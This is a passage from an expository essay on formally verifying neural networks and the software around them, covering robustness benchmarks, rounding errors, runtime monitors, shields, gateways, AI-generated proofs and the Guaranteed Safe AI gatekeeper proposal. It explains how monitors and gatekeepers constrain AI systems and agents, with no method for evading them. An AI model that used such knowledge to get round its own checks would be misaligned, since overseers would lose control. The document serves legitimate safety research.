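Memory also limits verification. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard bound-propagation programs must fit all their tables of weights and coefficients on one processor. They adapt techniques used to train large models to spread the tables over several processors. This should help with larger networks, but it will not tighten loose bounds.

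Training can make a network easier to verify. In certified training, the loss includes a penalty based on interval bounds, so the weights settle where even crude bounds prove robustness for many images. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. One of the 2026 benchmarks used six networks trained in this way. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

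| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
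| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A change of 2/255 moves each colour value by at most two of its 255 steps, which few people would notice. Networks protected against larger changes are much less accurate. At 8/255, they get fewer than 60% of the images right, on a task where the best ordinary networks exceed 99%.

Because of the timeouts, these results don't show which of the two networks is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if it is robust on every image that timed out, its true robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower network. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network alone took more than 16 days of computing time.

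### Proofs about small neighbourhoods

A certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images means 6,604 separate proofs, each covering only small changes to one photograph. A second photograph of the same subject, taken a moment later, almost certainly falls outside what any of these proofs covers, because some pixel will have changed by more than two steps. An engineer can still argue that the network will probably be robust on about 66% of similar images, but that is a probabilistic estimate from a sample, even though each certified result in the sample is proved.

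Researchers mostly prove local robustness because it is much easier to specify than what an image shows. Nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a cat", but researchers can require that the system's answer for an image labelled by a person stay the same when the pixels barely change.

Some benchmarks replace pixel noise with changes that could really happen. MetaRoom, for example, tests small movements of a robot's camera in a room. But the movements it allows are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the vibration of a working robot.

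Proofs can cover a whole operating range when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Ladner and colleagues single out the cersyve benchmark because, unlike most of the others, it requires properties to hold for every state of the controlled system within set limits. Its systems have two to six state variables, such as position and speed, and its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs, and no single pixel means anything on its own.

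Requiring local robustness at every input does not quite work either, because any classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries between its classes, and inputs right beside a boundary change class when they move slightly. Katz and colleagues therefore proved a weaker global property on small networks, that similar inputs must receive similar scores. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is a recent attempt to do better with zonotopes, shapes that record how several uncertain values vary together. Limited coverage is a harder problem than limited computing power, because a faster verifier would verify more neighbourhoods but still miss the inputs that nobody thought to include.

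### Rounding and wrong verdicts

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

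Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, warn that rounding alone can invalidate a certificate that holds in real arithmetic, and cite two 2021 papers on the problem. They recomputed most of their own certificates with outward rounding, which always rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up. The certificates still describe the network in real arithmetic, so they do not cover a deployed 32-bit version. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) widens its bounds as a precaution and lists a full rounding analysis as future work.

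Rounding also makes it harder to judge a verification competition. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with such an input, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to obey its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use that result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how a particular machine does the arithmetic.

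Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from a new tool, Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These figures overstate the number of false proofs because they include real counterexamples that a tool wrote to a file incorrectly. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug of this kind for part of its poor result. Most disputed queries have no known answer, so two of the benchmarks exist to catch such errors. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. The other, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, using much the same construction as the NP-completeness proof.

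This obstacle is the easiest of the five to overcome. PyRAT, which came third, already accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, and independently checkable certificates can expose faulty proofs. An aircraft manufacturer with a small network and one approved computer could reasonably expect to close the gap. A company that serves a model from thousands of machines and updates their software every week would find it much harder.

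### Language models

The usual robustness property doesn't transfer well to text. A slightly brighter photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but changing one letter turns "do not send the address" into "do now send the address", so the reply should change. Researchers tend to permit only certain edits, such as replacing words with synonyms. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the verifier encloses the embeddings of all permitted synonyms in a box or a similar shape.

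One approach is to verify only a small part of the system. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30. A separate network of about 4,000 parameters classifies the sentence from those 30 numbers. One such classifier recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box around the paraphrases of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a paraphrase that the researchers did not generate may land outside the box.

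*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verification method to a whole language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The method checks whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the input embeddings move by up to a given radius. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. Other tokens' embeddings are probably much further away, so the result probably covers no change that a person could type. The calculation also depends on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were unsound. With a multiplier of 2.0, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no unsound certificates. The result is not quite a proof, because the safety margin was chosen by testing.

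Realistic edits give less encouraging results. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, but the property "a synonym never changes the prediction" is false for this model, so even a better verifier could not prove it. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler network that imitates one of its layers, and Ladner and Althoff prove a narrower result, a bound on how far this network can differ from the real layer. They construct the set of possible inputs to each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

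Duong, Le and Nguyen also aim to verify larger models. In September 2026 they published *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose all the values a network might compute.

Xie and Alanwar note that sound verifiers for text models normally process every position in the input, so longer inputs take more computation to verify. They avoid this growth for small state-space models, an alternative to transformers that summarises everything read so far in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, one number in the state follows the rule h ← a·h + u, where u comes from the latest token and a, which is below 1, makes the influence of older tokens fade. Suppose a is 0.9 and an attacker can shift each u by up to 0.1. The largest possible shift in h, called r, then follows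 the rule r ← 0.9r + 0.1. Starting from 0, r rises towards 1 but never exceeds it, however long the text. Such bounds let Xie and Alanwar certify a classification after any number of repetitions of a passage, even if an attacker alters each copy differently within set limits. The certificates do not cover inserted or deleted words. Transformers have no such fading state, since attention can use any earlier token in the context.

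Output is an even larger problem, because a proof about the next token covers one step of a reply that may run to hundreds, and the possible continuations multiply with every step. A standard language model also gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so if the software selects tokens at random and can pick any of them, it has at least a tiny chance of producing any text. For the charity in the earlier example, the claim "no reply ever contains another donor's address" would therefore be false whatever the model's weights were. The charity could instead prove that such replies are extremely unlikely, or add software that blocks them.

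The charity's agent also looks up records and sends messages. To prove something about a whole conversation, a verifier would need a description of the database, any notes the agent keeps, and the people who write to it. Nobody has equations for how a stranger might try to persuade the agent, as engineers do for an aircraft's motion.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

For a small enough model, the simplest proof of accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives an exact figure, but it soon becomes unmanageable as inputs get longer. A model that picks the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. With ten numbers, it would have more than 10¹⁸.

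*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) describes a search for shorter proofs on this type of task. The researchers trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list and studied the weights to work out how the models did it. For instance, if a model's attention mostly goes to larger numbers, a proof can bound how often this fails without running the model on every list. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

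Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the loss was smaller when the proof strategy reflected the model's workings more faithfully. Understanding a network can therefore partly substitute for computation. The main difficulty was small irregularities in the models' weights that had no discernible pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each irregularity, and these assumptions add up to a weak guarantee, even though most of the irregularities may cancel out in the real network. If this holds for larger models, researchers seeking a compact proof about a language model would have to either explain nearly everything in its weights or accept a guarantee too weak to be useful.

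### Arguments from undecidability and incompleteness

Some people argue that verification must fail however much computing power is available. The best-known argument uses Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

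Suppose a verifier could decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a donor's address. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q silently and then prints a donor's address. The new program would never print an address exactly when Q runs forever, so the verifier could tell whether Q eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such verifier can exist.

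For a fixed neural network, this argument fails at the first step. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and accepts at most 1,024 at a time, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs of full length. A computer could in principle try all of these and the shorter ones. In practice this would take too much computation ever to finish, but a proof that exploits the network's structure might avoid that problem. Verification is also possible in principle for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, since complete verifiers for them always reach an answer eventually.

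Rice's theorem applies more strongly when a model can write and reread unlimited text. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Softmax transformers are Turing-complete*. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that a program can, given unlimited time and memory, so no single procedure can settle every question about what all such systems will eventually do. Deployed models have limited context, but an agent that stores notes in files comes closer to the unlimited case.

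Even there, the theorem rules out only a verifier that works for every program. Somebody may still be able to prove something about a particular program, as programmers and, increasingly, AI systems do for ordinary software. For example, suppose a program runs any code it is given for one second and then prints either "yes" or "no". A one-line proof shows that it never prints a donor's address, whatever code it runs.

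Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes a single interaction (the input, the AI system's output and the policy it should follow) as a string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem states that, for any sound formal system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

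P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose, for contradiction, that the formal system could prove such a statement. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in it. The length of this program is a constant plus roughly the number of digits in n, which is far less than n when n is large. So a program much shorter than n prints x, although the formal system has proved that no such program exists.

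This is correct, but it does not depend on P. The formal system fails because it cannot prove that x is complex, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity, but this does not follow. Suppose that the policy requires only that x begin with 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A verifier can certify all of them by checking the first digit, even strings of a million random digits whose randomness it cannot prove.

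Hasan recommends attaching to each output a proof that it complies, which a checker then verifies. The paper's remedy also suggests that complex interactions can have proofs of compliance, since otherwise there would be nothing to attach.

Despite these theorems, engineers can still choose systems that they can prove things about. Two-level lattice networks, which appear in VNN-COMP, have a structure that allows fast specialised verification algorithms, and certified training produces networks that suit existing algorithms. Both approaches restrict what a developer can build, and nobody has yet built a capable language model under such restrictions.

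## Can the software around a learned model be verified instead?

Developers who cannot prove much about a learned model can instead verify the ordinary code that limits its effects. Programmers write this code for a stated purpose, it is usually far smaller than the model, and the methods for verifying it are decades old. A proof about this code holds whatever the model does, even on inputs that nobody anticipated. But it covers only the harms that the code can block, and it also requires a description of the physical world if the system acts there.

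### A monitor with a fallback

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a system's actions during use and can override them. For example, a neural network might drive a warehouse robot while a monitor checks, ten times a second, whether the robot could still stop before the nearest obstacle if the network accelerated as hard as possible until the next check. Whenever the robot couldn't, the monitor switches to a fallback controller, a few lines of code that only apply the brakes.

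Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, a its greatest acceleration, b its braking deceleration and T the time between checks. Before the next check, the robot covers at most vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of at most v + aT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aT)²/2b. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only when

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

At 2 metres per second, with a = 1 and b = 2 (in metres per second squared) and a tenth of a second between checks, the robot needs about 1.31 metres.

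The proof shows that the robot has enough room to stop at every check, meaning d ≥ v²/2b. If this is true at one check and the network stays in control, the monitor's inequality guarantees enough room at the next check, however hard the network accelerates in between. If the fallback brakes instead, the robot gets closer to the obstacle, but the distance it needs to stop shrinks by the same amount. In both cases the robot still has room to stop at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every later one. A robot that starts with enough room therefore never hits a stationary obstacle.

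This proof assumes only that the network accelerates at no more than a, so the owner could replace the network with one a thousand times larger without changing the proof. Engineers have used this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex algorithm), since the 1990s.

The proof depends on the sensors and the floor. If the distance sensor can read 10 centimetres too long, the monitor must subtract 10 centimetres, and if the sensor cannot detect a glass door, no margin will help. The obstacle must stay where it is, the brakes must respond at once, and each check must finish on time. The value of b matters most. On a wet floor it might fall from 2 to 1, and a robot that had only just passed the check would then hit the wall at about 1.5 metres per second, even though every step of the proof was correct. The engineer could assume a wet floor from the start, but the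 robot would then need 2.41 metres instead of 1.31 and would often brake for no visible reason.

A monitor can also check for signs that its own assumptions are wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists checking new observations against the mathematical model of the environment as an extra layer of defence. If the robot brakes and slows less than expected, the floor is probably wet. The check may come too late to help with the current stop, but it is useful for the next one.

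### Shields

A shield blocks unsafe actions and lets the learned system choose among the rest. Suppose the same robot must never run out of power away from its charger. Each move uses one unit of charge, or two if the robot is carrying a heavy load. Software computes the shield in advance by working backwards. It first marks as lost every state in which the robot is away from the charger with too little charge for another move. Then it marks as lost every state from which each possible move could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more.

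In this example, the surviving states are those with at least two units of charge for every move back to the charger. If the robot has ten units and is three moves away, it may go one move further, because at worst it will have eight units and be four moves away. A second move outwards could leave it five moves away with six units, when it needs ten to get back, so the shield blocks that move and the robot has to turn back.

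In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues described two ways to apply a shield to reinforcement learning. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Both methods can also be used during training, when an agent is likely to try almost anything.

For an agent built on a language model, actions are usually calls to software tools, such as sending a message or issuing a refund. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for such agents. Runtime monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. The review also reports a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which intercepting most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion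 of the task. For example, an AI travel agent could cancel a customer's old ticket, which is allowed, and then try to buy a new one that exceeds the spending limit. The monitor would correctly block the purchase, but the customer might be left without a ticket.

### What the charity could prove

The charity with the e-mail agent could put a gateway between the agent and the donor database. The gateway would release a record only after the person writing had entered the six-digit code for that record, and the agent would begin each conversation with an empty memory. The charity could then prove that changing every other donor's record would not change the agent's reply to this person, given the same random draws. This holds because the gateway passes on nothing from the other records, so the agent receives the same inputs either way, and the same inputs and random draws produce the same reply.

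Security researchers call this property noninterference. It holds for every possible e-mail, in any language and however deceptive, whatever the model's weights. It also rules out the reply that Mrs Hall "has been extraordinarily generous", which a ban on copying fields would have allowed. A model that picks words at random could still produce a donor's real address by chance, but it would be no more likely to do so than if the database held a different address.

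The property fails if donor data can reach the agent by another route, such as a shared notes file or a model trained on the charity's old correspondence. Someone who steals a donor's code can also get that donor's record. The agent can no longer tell the treasurer who gave most last year, so the charity will want exceptions for its staff, and each exception needs its own rule and proof.

### The no-crash proofs of October 2026

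So far the proof covers only the gateway's design. A real gateway contains thousands of lines of code and uses libraries (code written by other people) to read e-mails and attachments. If an attacker sends a file that triggers a memory error in one of these libraries, they may be able to take over the whole program and ignore its rules.

Proving that real code lacks such errors used to take a great deal of work. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about 20 person-years on some 8,700 lines of C and finished in 2009. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But few companies could spend two person-years on every thousand lines of code.

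In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported proofs on a far larger scale. They began with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the result. For 239 entry points in 123 libraries, Anthropic's model Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code.)

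The team turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property in the proof assistant Rocq. Rocq's kernel, the small program at its core, checked the proof. If Claude makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes this principle from a funding call by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA): "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

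The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or roughly 750,000 lines per entry point, which is far more than anyone will read. The work took a few weeks. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to seL4, whose team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. A program can pass the no-crash test and still give wrong answers, as an image library would if it turned every photograph upside down. The proofs also don't cover other ways of using the same libraries, or the entry points for which Claude found no proof. Anthropic published the specifications for those entry points so that others can try to find one. Where Claude patched a bug, the proof applies only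 to the patched code, so it doesn't protect users who keep the old version.

Each proof also assumes a model of the computer, in which the program runs on a single thread of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and under a mathematical description of Linux. Most servers and laptops have x86 or ARM processors, and the same source code becomes different machine code on each. The proofs therefore don't cover the machine code that runs on them, though their users probably still benefit because most memory errors come from the source code.

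Verifying compiled code still has advantages. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that such a proof doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs, and that one processor model works for programs written in many languages. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 chose x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. They published a proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish, which they believe is the first of its kind.

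### When proofs are cheap

Anthropic could take its specifications from existing fuzz tests, and "does not crash" means much the same thing for every program. Most properties people care about take more work to specify. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the reference code for Signal, the encrypted messaging system. One is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents wrote the proofs on their own. The roughly 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

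A kernel can check the 6.5 million lines without help, but people have to read the other 26,000, about 500 printed pages, because no program can check whether they describe the security that Signal's users expect. Ten years ago, a team with a good specification still needed years to complete the proof. Now the proof may take days, and most of the human effort goes into deciding what to prove and checking the description of the machine.

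Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, make this argument in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who used a couple of short prompts to have a model translate a software kit into formal language, which led to 16 bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but add that such an exercise does not show whether the code is correct, because the model also defined "correct".

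The risk of a meaningless specification is greatest when an AI system writes both the specification and the proof. Any program satisfies the property "if the input is both shorter and longer than 64 MB, the program does not crash", because no such input exists, and a proof checker would accept the proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to assume a verified system had a meaningful specification, because researchers would not risk years of work and their reputations on a trivial one. AI has removed much of that protection. Keles wants people to name the property and the system instead of speaking of "formally verified software", which seems right and easy to do.

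Translating requirements automatically has not solved the problem. The studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* show that when models translate ordinary language into formulas, the formulas are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. If the charity's rule is "never send a donor's record to a stranger" but the formula covers only attachments, every proof built on the formula will be valid, yet the agent could still paste the record into the body of an e-mail. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that the formal description must also match the deployed system, so after a software update the charity can have a valid proof about a program it no longer runs.

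### The software that runs the model

The code that runs a language model is ordinary software with an unusually clear specification, because the model's next-token probabilities are a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Fast implementations are more complicated because they process many users' requests together, store results for reuse and split memory into pages. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a new project with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, and identifies this code as a promising target. The aim would be to prove that the fast version computes the same function as a simple one.

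For the charity, such a proof could rule out a bug that mixed one user's text into another user's reply. It would not show whether the reply was wise, because software that correctly implements a badly behaved model will still behave badly.

Researchers have also looked at the wider infrastructure. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a June 2026 expert survey by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that proofs will secure a large share of the vulnerable components but not remove every risk. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines formal methods with strict partitions and data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one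 direction. The main purpose is to stop hostile states from stealing or tampering with a model.

### Proofs that rest on estimates

Physical components fail at random, so a useful property often has to limit a probability. A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a list of a system's states, with the probability of each step between them, and calculates the exact probability of an outcome. Suppose that the warehouse robot develops a fault with probability 0.001 in any hour and that its monitor misses 1% of faults. An unhandled fault then has probability

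0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour

or one in 100,000.

A model checker becomes useful when the question concerns more than one hour. Suppose that a fault the monitor catches takes the robot out of service for good, and let x be the probability that the robot ever has an unhandled fault. In each hour it carries on with probability 0.999, retires safely with probability 0.00099 and has an unhandled fault with probability 0.00001. This gives

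x = 0.999x + 0.00001

so x = 0.01, or 1%. If mechanics repair the robot and return it to work after each caught fault, the chance of an unhandled fault within 10,000 hours is about 9.5%, and over an unlimited time it is certain. The monitor is equally good in both cases. Real models can have millions of states, and the checker solves one equation of this kind for each.

Like the proof about the six-digit code, these results depend on their premises, which here are estimates from tests or experience. The multiplication also assumes that the monitor misses 1% of the faults that actually occur. That rate may be wrong if engineers measured it on faults unlike the real ones, or if the monitor and the network share a camera. Suppose that dirt on the lens causes one fault in ten, and that the monitor misses half of those and 1% of the rest. It then misses 5.9% of all faults, which makes an unhandled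 fault nearly six times as likely. In the worst case, whatever causes a fault always makes the monitor miss it too, and the probability of an unhandled fault is the full 0.001 per hour, a hundred times the original answer.

Engineers who don't know the exact probabilities can use ranges. If the fault probability is between 0.0005 and 0.002 and the monitor misses between 0.5% and 3% of real faults, the answer is between 0.0000025 and 0.00006 per hour. The upper figure is six times the single-number answer, and is more useful if the engineers can defend the ranges.

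### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues extended this strategy to advanced AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model and produces a certificate that others can check.

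In one version, which its supporters call a gatekeeper, the AI system doesn't have to be verified. It submits a plan or software together with a proof, and trusted software puts the submission into effect only if the proof passes. For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model might contain equations for power flow and ranges for demand and weather, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, suggests setting the limit relative to the risk if the system did nothing, so that it isn't held responsible for blackouts that would have happened anyway.

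Finding a proof about such a grid directly may be too hard, so Ammann favours certificates that are difficult to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target and shrinks at every step. Suppose a controller reduces the error x in the grid's frequency by the rule x ← 0.8x. Then V = x² is multiplied by 0.64 at each step, which proves that the error approaches zero from any starting value. For a system with thousands of variables, nobody could write down V by hand. An AI system can train a second neural network to serve as V, and a verifier can check that it falls everywhere in the region that matters. Verifiers have difficulty with large networks, but the network that serves as V can be much smaller than a language model.

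### Critics and defenders

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world model is the weak point. In Dickson's view, physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start. Predictions also need initial data about the state of the world, and nobody can measure a human body or a city in enough detail. Dickson compares the proposal with the models structural engineers use to estimate forces in buildings and bridges, and concludes that its supporters hope for much stronger guarantees than such models give.

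Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, replied that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena, and that engineering disciplines have built formal models on them. This is a weak answer to the practical problem. Engineers measure the grip of a wet warehouse floor rather than calculating it from the laws that govern electrons, and the measurement can be out of date as soon as someone spills a drink.

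Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them possible, whereas critics often imagine having to verify the world as they find it. For example, a warehouse owner can lay a rough floor, fence off the aisles and limit the robots' speed until a simple model is good enough. Omohundro's aim is also more modest than some readers assume. He wants to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, not to prove that a general AI system will always behave well.

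That aim avoids the hardest kind of specification. Proving that a server resists attack requires a description of the server, while proving that an agent harms nothing else requires a description of everything else, including undiscovered bugs in other companies' servers that a harmless-looking request might trigger. Biology is harder still, because proving that a new strand of DNA is harmless would require a model of the people it might infect. The dispute is therefore partly about which harms matter most. Omohundro's programme has good prospects against an AI system that breaks into computers, but it offers much less against one that persuades people or designs a pathogen in a laboratory that no gatekeeper controls.

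Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts both that such guarantees are feasible for advanced AI and that developers who insisted on them could remain competitive. Max Tegmark and Omohundro had addressed feasibility in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), where they expected AI to find the proofs, so that people would need to trust only a short, simple checker. The proofs of October and November 2026 strongly support this expectation for conventional software. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that AI could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Nobody has done this for a large language model.

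Tegmark's answer on competition is that no company loses by demonstrating safety before release if governments require every company to do it. The argument is sound, but it depends on governments acting together, and so far Hatfield-Dodds's doubts look justified. Even the proposal's main public funder has stopped planning around an agreement between governments.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

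That funder is ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme began with a £59 million budget and Dalrymple as director. The programme's 2024 plan aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

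The programme has also dropped its plan to develop specialised machine learning. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), its leadership said they would probably have selected no team for that work, because they expected ordinary AI models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for the work went to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. This looks like a good decision, given what Claude proved a year later.

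According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is now funding eight further projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. Their targets include the containment of AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Controllers for energy, transport and medical devices, with a certified monitor and backup, remain a later goal. Ammann expects people to work mostly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and the programme is funding tools to help them write and audit both. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

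## How do we learn whether a specification matches the intended purpose?

People check whether a specification is right by comparing what it permits and forbids with what they need. A proof cannot do this, because it takes the specification as given. Some mistakes are found on paper or in simulation, but others appear only after hundreds of hospitals have installed a product.

### A failed property that was itself wrong

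When Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks, the mistake turned out to be in the property. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, which sounds reasonable. But the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so if the last advisory was a turn, a network may keep recommending a turn even though the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, which makes some sense, since advice that changed every second would be hard to follow.

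By contrast, when property 8 failed, the network was at fault. A verifier reports both failures the same way, so someone who understands aviation has to look at the counterexample and decide whether to change the network or the property.

A property can also permit too much, and one way to check is to imagine the worst system that would still satisfy it. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" in certain situations where an intruder is straight ahead. A program that always answers "strong left" satisfies both, and would fly the aircraft in circles. Property 5, which requires "strong right" in one region, rules out that program, but not one that answers "strong right" in that region and "strong left" everywhere else.

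### Good advice that ends in a collision

The ten properties cover one advisory at a time, but during a flight each turn changes the aircraft's position, which changes the networks' next inputs and may change the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks and the aircraft were safe together. They assumed much easier conditions than a real system would face: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

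Their search starts from the collisions and works backwards. They counted a situation as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and had no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into boxes, each covering a small range of positions, speeds and headings (for example, 100 feet per second of speed and 1.5 degrees of heading). They also divided them by the previous advisory, of which there were five possibilities, and by whether the aircraft were closing vertically, which made 1,267,200 boxes in total.

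For each box, a program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was, say, "weak left". It rounds these situations to a grid and runs the networks on them. If no network would have advised "weak left" there, the program drops that route into the box as impossible. Otherwise, it goes back another second and repeats the check. If the program drops every route, no flight can reach the box. If a route leads back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system first switches on, the program has found a complete flight that ends in a near-collision.

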